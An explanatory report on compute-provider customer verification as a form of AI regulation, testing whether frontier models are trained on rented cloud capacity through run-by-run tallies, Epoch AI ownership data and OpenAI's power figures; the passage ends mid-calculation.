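# Is frontier AI trained on rented cloud capacity? The factual premise of customer verification at compute providers

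## The claim that frontier AI is trained on rented cloud capacity

Customer verification at compute providers is a proposed form of AI regulation. Companies that supply large amounts of computing power would have to establish who their customers are, record how much each one uses and, in some versions, report the largest or riskiest customers to a government. The requirement comes from banking, where it is called know-your-customer (KYC). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out an early detailed version for the United States.

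The proposal to verify customers at compute providers depends on whether the developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models rent the machines they train on, mostly from a few large cloud companies. If they do, those companies already control the developers' access to chips, and a rule addressed to them would cover nearly every developer it needs to. If the developers own their machines, the cloud companies have no customer to verify.

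### What a training run needs

A developer trains a language model by running a huge amount of text through it and repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs measures the size of a training run. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. "Compute" loosely means the chips and the time spent using them.

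To find how many chips a run takes, divide its FLOP by what one chip gets through in the time allowed. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, did this for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report. They arrived at about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, assuming that each chip achieves 34% of its rated speed. That looks somewhat high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a rating of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a chip with the same peak speed, and with that rating the sum is

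10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.34 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 38,000 chips.

Either way, the run needs tens of thousands of chips for three months, and the chips must constantly exchange results over a very fast network. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this required chips in the same location, though developers can also spread a run over several clusters, which is harder to engineer.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. In mid-2026 it listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Runs are also getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI calculates that this has to stop once they reach around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

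Few companies can assemble such a machine. One reason is the hardware cost of the leading systems, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows doubling roughly every year from 2019. Another is power. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, a capacity that in 2023 seemed enough for a large training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts power use at 1,453 watts per installed H100, so 10 megawatts can power about 7,000 of them. The 90-day run above would need five to nine times as much power, before cooling.

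### Who supplies it, and what renting means

Hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle). A *hyperscaler cloud* is only the part of such a company that rents capacity to outsiders. Meta has no cloud division, as Epoch AI points out, and Google divides its chips among outside customers, its own laboratory Google DeepMind and products such as search.

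Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, had about 850 megawatts of active data centers at the end of 2025. There are dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Microsoft, a hyperscaler, leases some capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, so a developer with a Microsoft contract may be training on a neocloud's machines.

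Either kind may involve a landlord, a company that provides the land, building and power connection while someone else supplies the chips. The landlord knows its tenant, but the lease gives it no way to measure what the chips do.

An in-house owner trains on hardware that belongs to the developer or its parent company. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* says that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Yet of the five large American developers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic predominantly rent. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use a parent's hardware, though Meta also rents some. The apparent conflict is partly resolved if a laboratory inside Google counts as not owning Google's chips. That would be the wrong way to count for customer verification, since Google has no outside customer to check when DeepMind starts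 a training run.

States also supply computing power, through national laboratories and public supercomputers, but their share has shrunk. The public sector held less than 20% of the AI supercomputer performance that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* tallied for 2025. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that governments outside the US support, made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales that year. Companies appear to own most of those projects, which makes many of them neoclouds as well.

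A developer rents a set number of chips of a given type, connected in a particular way, for a fixed period, and operates them remotely. The provider bills by the chip-hour. Anyone can rent a few chips on demand, but orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, as Egan and Heim observe, so the provider learns of a very large run before it begins. The largest contracts run for years. The provider keeps the machines throughout. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, Heim and Egan describe what the customer gets as "point-in-time computing power", which the provider can restrict or shut off.

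A provider is attractive to a regulator because it can see a customer's chip types, hours, power draw and network traffic. It can calculate an upper limit on the FLOP the customer has used from the chip types and hours alone, so it does not need the customer's code or data, which it normally cannot see.

### The premise as two papers state it

Egan and Heim argue that AI requires so much compute that the cost of running one's own data centers makes this "impractical for most AI designers and operators". In defining a compute provider, they add that it is a cloud company "in the majority of cases" for AI development. Five months later, Heim, Egan and colleagues also cite upfront cost and economies of scale to explain why developers "often access large-scale compute" through cloud services. They say the most advanced AI research happens "at or with" the hyperscalers.

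The hedges in these sentences limit what they claim. Most AI designers and operators are small, and what is impractical for them may be routine for the few companies that train frontier models. The phrase "at or with" covers two situations that customer verification has to distinguish. Google trains "at" a hyperscaler when it uses its own chips, so there is no supplier to do the checking, whereas OpenAI trains "with" one when it uses Microsoft's chips, and Microsoft is the supplier. Neither paper supports these sentences with a count of training runs.

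Both papers acknowledge the gap. Egan and Heim wanted to leave room for in-house capacity above the threshold and thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to keep the same records on themselves. They also warned that covering these companies would likely require extra legal authority, because the order they hoped to build on concerned cloud services.

Heim and colleagues went further, preferring the term "compute provider" to "cloud" partly to include firms like Meta that mainly supply themselves. They insisted that a company should not escape the rules by labelling its usage internal, and they stated that many AI developers operate their own data centers. They worried about collusion where the provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from fast progress and so from false reports. As safeguards, they suggested outside scrutiny, whistleblower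 schemes and perhaps direct inspection.

That is a sensible answer, but it changes the scheme, which was originally attractive because an independent company would have its own records of what the developer used. A developer that reports on its own data center is self-reporting, which Heim and colleagues themselves say is not always reliable. Proposals addressed only to cloud providers still keep appearing, such as *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology.

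### Three claims inside the premise

The premise contains three claims. The *rental claim* is that most frontier training runs use capacity rented from a company other than the developer. The *concentration claim* is that this rented capacity comes mostly from a few hyperscaler clouds. The *coverage claim* is that a verification duty on cloud providers would therefore reach most frontier training. People tend to assert them together, but some can be true without the others, as a hypothetical year with ten frontier runs shows.

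If developers rent capacity for eight of the ten runs, each from a different neocloud, the rental claim is true but the concentration claim is false. The regulator would have to find eight suppliers, some of which may not have existed two years earlier.

Suppose instead that seven runs take place in-house and the other three all use Amazon's cloud. The rental claim is then false, even though the concentration claim is true because one company hosts every rented run. Statistics showing that a few companies dominate the cloud market would be accurate, but they would not apply to the seven in-house runs.

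If American developers carried out all ten runs on capacity rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the rental and concentration claims would both hold, but a duty that applies only to foreign customers would cover none of the runs. This case is plausible because the rules that the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024 concerned foreign customers. Conversely, a law that counted internal use as provision, as Heim and colleagues would like, could cover all ten runs even if nobody rented. How a law defines a provider can therefore matter as much as who owns the chips.

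### Most of what?

A claim about "most frontier training" needs a unit, and there are four obvious ones. Counting runs gives every run above some cut-off the same weight, while counting FLOP weights each run by its size. Counting capacity adds up the chips available to each developer, whatever they are used for, and counting spending adds up what developers pay for compute.

Because chips differ, computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e. Real training runs achieve less than these peak rates.

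Here are five invented runs, each by a different developer:

| Run | Supplier | Size of run (FLOP) | Developer's capacity (H100e) | Developer's compute spending that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hyperscaler cloud | 2 × 10²⁵ | 300,000 | $5 billion |
| B | Hyperscaler cloud | 3 × 10²⁵ | 150,000 | $2.5 billion |
| C | Neocloud | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50,000 | $1 billion |
| D | In-house | 10 × 10²⁵ | 100,000 | $0.5 billion |
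| E | In-house | 30 × 10²⁵ | 200,000 | $10 billion |
| **Rented share** | 60% of runs | 20% | 63% | 45% |

Developer A has a large fleet because it serves many users, but its training run is modest. D bought its chips years ago and now pays for little besides electricity, while E bought all of its chips this year. The rental claim is true when measured by number of runs or by capacity, but false when measured by FLOP or by spending. The concentration claim also depends on the measure, since the two hyperscaler clouds supply half of the rented FLOP but 90% of the rented capacity.

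For a duty that starts at a FLOP threshold, as Egan and Heim propose, the number of runs seems the closest match to what a regulator wants to know, because one unseen run above the threshold is a failure, whatever its share of the total. But this count is very sensitive to the threshold. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and gave a compute figure for 25 of them. Only two of those 25 reach 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labels the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The count at a fixed threshold also grows over time. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

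The same list shows that shares of FLOP and shares of runs can differ widely in real data too. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is one of 25 models (4%) but accounts for 37% of their combined FLOP. Many of the other figures are inferred from benchmark scores, with an average error of about a factor of two, so the 37% is approximate, but no plausible correction brings it near 4%. Sparse disclosure is another difficulty. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports no indication of what hardware was used for at least 40% of top models, let alone who owned it.

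Capacity and spending are easier to estimate, but both mostly reflect uses other than training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The equivalent share for final training runs was about 23% at MiniMax and about 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. A cloud bill can therefore show that a developer rents capacity, but not where its largest training run took place.

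Capacity is also not proportional to spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's bill, but its data-center capacity in gigawatts at the end of that year was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. The capacity figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which is a reason for some caution. Epoch AI offers several other explanations for the gap, including that Anthropic's growth came late in the year and that it uses cheaper chips.

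## What developers have reported about where their models were trained

OpenAI has named the compute supplier for several of its recent models. Anthropic names its suppliers but does not say which models were trained on whose hardware. In both cases, other companies own the machines. Developers outside China probably rented the hardware for most of their training runs since 2023. However, most of the FLOP in runs with a public estimate were performed in-house, because two runs by xAI are far larger than the rest. The FLOP result may only reflect which developers publish enough for outsiders to estimate a run's size.

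### OpenAI's move from Microsoft to Oracle

In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud). OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 that December with *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and again credited Azure data centers, in a passage that Wccftech quoted. It also named Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 chips of the newer Blackwell generation. The passage describes OpenAI's training infrastructure in general, so it is slightly weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 was trained on Azure than the August statement is for GPT-5.

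NVIDIA reports that OpenAI trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, entirely on GB200 NVL72 systems. Both Microsoft and Oracle supplied OpenAI with such systems, so the report does not identify the host.

By April the host had changed. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, at the main site of Stargate, its data-center program. Although OpenAI calls this "our flagship Stargate site", it says the site operates on Oracle's cloud, and Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. For customer verification purposes, OpenAI is therefore Oracle's customer there.

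GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said this was its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the training) at "its Stargate site in Texas". That description fits Abilene, so Oracle was probably the supplier, though this is an inference. The chips also fit Abilene. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive on the Grace Blackwell hardware used for Astra. The article treats the 100,000 as server racks, which would mean 7.2 million chips, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the figure refers to individual GPUs.

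OpenAI probably also trained its earlier models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, on Microsoft's cloud. By the end of 2025 it was calling Microsoft a long-standing partner. If those models were trained there, Microsoft could have kept a nearly complete record of OpenAI's training for about five years, but the record would not have included GPT-5.5 and probably not Astra.

### Anthropic's suppliers and Mistral's missing one

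Anthropic (2026) says it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It calls Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner". The largest part of the Amazon capacity is Project Rainier, which Amazon describes as a cluster spread over several data centers in the United States. Albergotti (2025) reports in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that the data centers are in three states.

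In 2026 Anthropic said that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude". Serving means running finished models for users, and Anthropic does not say how many of the chips it uses for training. The figure is evidence that Anthropic rents chips on a very large scale, but it does not show how large any particular training run was or where it took place.

They also arrived too late for the Claude models whose size anyone has estimated. Epoch AI dates the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle to June 2025, when it reached the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, a month after Claude Opus 4 came out. The only link between the older models and Amazon is the companies' general relationship, which Anthropic dates to 2023. Anthropic almost certainly rented the hardware for all of these models, but it is much less certain who supplied it in each case.

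The table below includes two models from the French developer Mistral. Epoch AI estimated the size of Mistral Large by dividing its known training cost by the rental prices of Scaleway, a cloud company. The use of Scaleway's prices is not evidence that Mistral trained there. For Mistral Large 2, Epoch AI combined details of the training cluster with benchmark scores. The two runs together account for less than 2% of the FLOP in the table, so where Mistral trained them affects a count of runs but has little effect on FLOP totals.

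### The runs, one by one

The table starts from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. It leaves out the four Chinese models and eight others that have no FLOP figure, four from OpenAI and four from Google. It adds Grok 4 and five later OpenAI models. GPT-3 appears as the earliest case but is not counted in the tallies because it was roughly a hundred times smaller than GPT-4. The table includes no Claude, Gemini or Llama models from after mid-2025, so OpenAI is overrepresented among the latest models.

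Sizes are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. "Stated" means that the developer named the host. "Inferred" means that the host follows from what is known about the developer or its sites. "Unknown" means that the available account identifies the chips but not their supplier. "Not checked" means that the host was not looked up, so the developer may well have named it.

| Model | Year | Size (10²⁵ FLOP) | Host | Hardware owner | Source for host | Confidence |
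|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.02–0.03 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 2.2 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Inflection-2 | 2023 | 1.0 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 1.6 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
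| Mistral Large | 2024 | 1.1 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 1.6 | Amazon, Google or both | Supplier | Anthropic | Inferred |
| Inflection-2.5 | 2024 | 1.0 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Aramco Metabrain | 2024 | 1.1 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 3.8 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 3.6 | Amazon, Google or both | Supplier | Anthropic | Inferred |
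| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 1.8 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 2.1 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Grok-2 | 2024 | 3.0 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 46 | xAI's Colossus site | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Epoch AI | Inferred |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 | Amazon, Google or both | Supplier | Anthropic | Inferred |
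| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | 5.2 (preliminary) | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 5.0 | Amazon, Google or both | Supplier | Anthropic | Inferred |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 15 | Amazon, Google or both | Supplier | Anthropic | Inferred |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 50 | xAI's Colossus site | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Epoch AI | Inferred |
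| GPT-5 | 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, or a company it leases from | OpenAI | Stated |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | No figure | Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, or a company it leases from | Wccftech, quoting OpenAI | Stated |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | No figure | Unknown | Unknown | NVIDIA (chips only) | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | No figure | Oracle, at Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI, Epoch AI | Stated |
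| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | No figure | Stargate site in Texas, probably Abilene | Probably Oracle | Axios | Site stated, supplier inferred |

Site records can be misleading evidence about past training runs. Epoch AI's September 2024 entry for Colossus 1 lists Anthropic as the user, but the site was then new and xAI's own. Anthropic became a customer later, so anyone relying on the entry to study earlier runs would wrongly attribute xAI's hardware to Anthropic.

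### Two tallies

Without the models marked "not checked", 12 training runs remain. Developers rented the hardware for nine of them, and xAI used its own for two. It is unknown whether OpenAI rented the hardware for the remaining run, GPT-5.3-Codex. The sample is unrepresentative, because it includes five runs by OpenAI and five by Anthropic but none by Google or Meta.

A second version fills the gaps by assuming that each developer followed its usual practice. It counts all of OpenAI's runs, including GPT-5.3-Codex, as rented, and Google's and Meta's as in-house, although Meta also rents capacity. Seven runs remain unclassified: two each by Mistral and Inflection, plus Nemotron-4, Aramco Metabrain and Grok-2.

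| Tally | Rented | In-house | Open | Rented share, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs, without "not checked" | 9 | 2 | 1 | 75–83% |
| FLOP, the 7 of these with an estimate | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 9.6 × 10²⁶ | 0 | 23% |
| Runs, gaps filled by developer | 14 | 6 | 7 | 52–78% |
| FLOP, the 22 of these with an estimate | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 11.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 26–33% |

The lowest share treats every open run as in-house and the highest treats every one as rented.

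The rental claim holds by number of runs, but only narrowly at the lowest estimated share. Epoch AI does not list a new release separately if the developer built it on an existing large model. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex were made by further training the model underlying GPT-5, they should be excluded, and the lowest share falls to 48%.

The claim fails when runs are weighted by FLOP, and the open runs are all too small to change that. Grok-3 and Grok 4 alone make up 58% of the total. Uncertainty about Claude Opus 4's training compute also makes little difference. Epoch AI thinks the model probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and across that range the lowest rented share varies only between 21% and 28%.

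None of the recent OpenAI runs has a compute estimate, so the FLOP tally omits them all. Together they would need to add between 5.7 × 10²⁶ and 8.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to bring the rented share up to half, depending on the open runs. Astra alone may have been that large. Counting missing Google runs would lower the rented share.

Every supplier named in the table is a hyperscaler, if Oracle counts as one. If it does not, the two newest OpenAI runs are exceptions. Runs listed under "Azure" may also have used chips that Microsoft did not own, because Microsoft leases capacity from neoclouds.

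### Whether Grok 4 is still the largest run

In late September 2026, almost three weeks after OpenAI announced Astra, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary looks out of date, because it also lists New Carlisle as the largest known AI data center, at about 700,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's entry for Abilene, with satellite images from July, gives 1.02 million. The omission of Astra is therefore weak evidence about the size of its training run.

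Astra's chip count allows a rough check. A GB200 chip has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100. With the same 34% of rated speed and 90 days as in the earlier example, 100,000 of them would get through

100,000 × 2.5 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.34 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At that rate, the run would have passed Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations after about 69 days. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the time, because these chips process them about twice as fast. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that all 100,000 chips worked on the run throughout. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was not discussing Astra's internal details.

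OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest run ever also gives some indication of Astra's size, because an earlier OpenAI run, GPT-4.5, may have been close to Grok 4 in size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million in a note, and the cost of GPT-4.5 at probably slightly less. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list, which gives GPT-4.5 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's total. If the cost comparison is the better guide, Astra's training compute was at least close to Grok 4's. Raising the GPT-4.5 figure to, say, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would also raise the lowest rented share in the FLOP tally from 26% to 38%.

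Grok 4 therefore remains the largest run with a public estimate, but it is probably no longer the largest run.

### Who publishes, and what that does to the tallies

Estimates of a run's size are best when the developer publishes either the size of the model and its training data or the number of chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI lists figures for 21 runs outside China and rates six as high-precision: Inflection-2, Nemotron-4, two Llama models, Grok-2 and Grok-3. None of the six is by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI could copy a total directly from the developer's announcement for only one of the 21 runs, Inflection-2.

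Epoch AI has to estimate the training compute of closed developers' models from limited information, such as a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Similar comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet only narrow its training compute to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of nine. Without such comments, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. This does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training alone would predict. The list gives no figure for these models or for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all eight models without a figure are from OpenAI or Google.

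Parts of the field still disclose training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found compute values for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Since 2010 the number of models with a value has grown by 18% a year, compared with 12% for notable models overall. Epoch AI also thinks the public probably knows of the largest models at any given time. But knowing that a model exists does not reveal its size, and the gaps in disclosure have been at companies with some of the largest fleets.

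This is a selection effect, because whether a run enters the FLOP tally depends on how open its developer is, and openness correlates with whether the developer owns or rents its chips. xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, have talked freely about their hardware, which xAI owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and have said much less about the size of their runs. Among those three, the tally will therefore overrepresent in-house capacity. Google also trains on its own hardware but has not disclosed the size of its runs, which counteracts this bias by an unknown amount.

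Choosing a stricter cut-off makes the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute when it came out, and other Epoch AI work uses the top five. Both definitions suit a moving frontier better than a fixed compute threshold, but they require a ranking, and nobody can rank runs of unknown size. Only three runs in the table have an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, and xAI did two of them in-house. Even Epoch AI's conservative scenario projected about ten notable models above that threshold by 2027.

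### Why a 2026 model may have no single host

A recent model can be trained on several groups of chips in different places, so a table with one host per model may be incomplete. Listing one host was a fair approximation when nearly all of the work was *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because that stage needs tightly connected chips. In recent models, the later stages, known as post-training, rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. Separate groups of chips can do that, in other buildings or on another company's cloud, as long as they regularly receive the latest version of the model.

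Post-training used to take too little compute to matter to the question of where models are trained. Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, and illustrates this with GPT-4.5, at $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With newer methods, the same $2 million of post-training can reach the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining, which raises post-training's share of the total from 1% to 9%. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would match the $20 million of pretraining in four months, though Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year.

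Developers may run experiments somewhere other than where they do the final training run. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who regards such experiments as essential before a developer commits to a long and expensive run. A supplier that hosts only the final run sees little of the experimental work that led to it.

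Developers' accounts suggest that some training is already split across clusters or suppliers. OpenAI lists two generations of chips behind GPT-5.2, which suggests more than one cluster, though all of the hardware was in Azure data centers. Anthropic says that it matches each workload to the chips best suited to it. If it used both Trainium chips and TPUs for one Claude model, that model probably had two suppliers, but Anthropic has not described the split for any particular model. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising the training of OpenAI's Astra, a first for the company. Those models also used computing power, and it is unclear whether that counts toward Astra's total.

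Spreading a training run over several sites doesn't hinder verification when one company supplies them all. Amazon, for example, can add up what Anthropic uses across the three states of Project Rainier. When a developer uses two suppliers, neither can calculate the total alone. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining on one cloud and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning on another, the model has taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither supplier has seen the customer cross 10²⁶.

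## Estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them

A count of training runs depends on which developers disclose the size of their runs. Outsiders can estimate computing capacity more easily, using chip sales, electricity use and spending, even when a developer publishes nothing about its models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all of their chips, had about 48% of the capacity available to the five largest American developers. These estimates are uncertain, and the true share could easily be above or below half.

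The figures come from two Epoch AI datasets. AI Chip Owners estimates which companies own the world's AI chips, and AI Chip Users estimates how much capacity each developer has available. The chips at Abilene, for example, count as Oracle's in the first and OpenAI's in the second. Neither dataset reports how much capacity each owner rents to other companies, which is what the concentration claim is about.

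### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each type the manufacturers sold, mainly from their revenue and average chip prices, and then divides the chips among buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it divides them.

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys, but it has repeatedly said that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the split against each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, a smaller share of Meta's capital spending would have gone to Nvidia than in 2024, which is implausible in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch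 AI therefore raised its estimate for Meta to about 13%. It puts Microsoft at 21%, Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and Oracle at 7–8%.

Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than other buyers, so their share of chips is slightly larger than their share of revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, they get 3–6% more chips per dollar than average.

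Epoch AI assigns every TPU through 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, since neither company is known to have delivered them to outside buyers by then. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of its data centers, and CoreWeave's from the chip counts and power figures it discloses. The dataset leaves out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which were a small part of their fleets.

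### What the hyperscalers' 71% includes

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its earlier estimate was about two-thirds, up from about 60%. A correction probably explains much of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the "Other" category had wrongly included about 1 million H100e that belonged to Oracle. If the five companies own 14.2 million H100e, removing that million from a world total of 21 million raises their share from 68% to 71%.

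Hyperscalers keep much of the compute they own for themselves, so the ownership figure does not establish the earlier post's claim that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic "depend almost entirely on these hyperscalers" for compute. The claim may still be close to the truth.

Meta, the clearest case, owned about 2.3 million H100e and had no cloud business when Epoch AI compiled the data. Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Its finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, but that half includes business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that such use takes up about 35% of the Cloud half, which would leave only about a third of Google's machine-learning compute for outside customers' other work.

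These figures give a rough estimate of how many chips the hyperscalers could be renting out. Subtracting Meta's chips from the 14.2 million leaves 11.9 million. Subtracting the two-thirds of Google's chips that it keeps for its own models and products leaves 8.5 million, or 43% of the world total. Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their chips themselves, which would lower the figure further. But the figure excludes the neocloud capacity that Microsoft resells, because Epoch AI counts those chips as the neoclouds'.

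A second problem with using the 71% is that most AI compute is not used by OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 2.9 million H100e. Owners other than the five hyperscalers held about 5.8 million H100e. Chinese companies had about 1 million of that and xAI about 550,000, which leaves more than 4 million. The ownership totals are therefore consistent with OpenAI and Anthropic renting every chip they used from neoclouds and smaller owners.

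Evidence about their suppliers indicates that OpenAI and Anthropic got their computing capacity mainly from a few large companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main sources, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana alone had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, equal to roughly 40% of Anthropic's estimated capacity. For Anthropic in 2025, this supports the claim of concentration much better than any figure about the world's chips.

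### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e

The estimate for OpenAI is better grounded than the one for the other renter, because OpenAI has published its power capacity. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). She describes the company's approach as "partnering rather than owning".

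Epoch AI first has to decide what the 1.9 gigawatts measures. A data center's total power includes cooling and electrical losses, while its IT power covers only the computing equipment. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power. If OpenAI meant total power, its fleet would come to just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. The model also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way and for the possibility that OpenAI's figure is somewhat off. Using the middle value of each adjustment,

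1,900 MW × 0.99 × 1.04 ≈ 1,950 MW of IT power.

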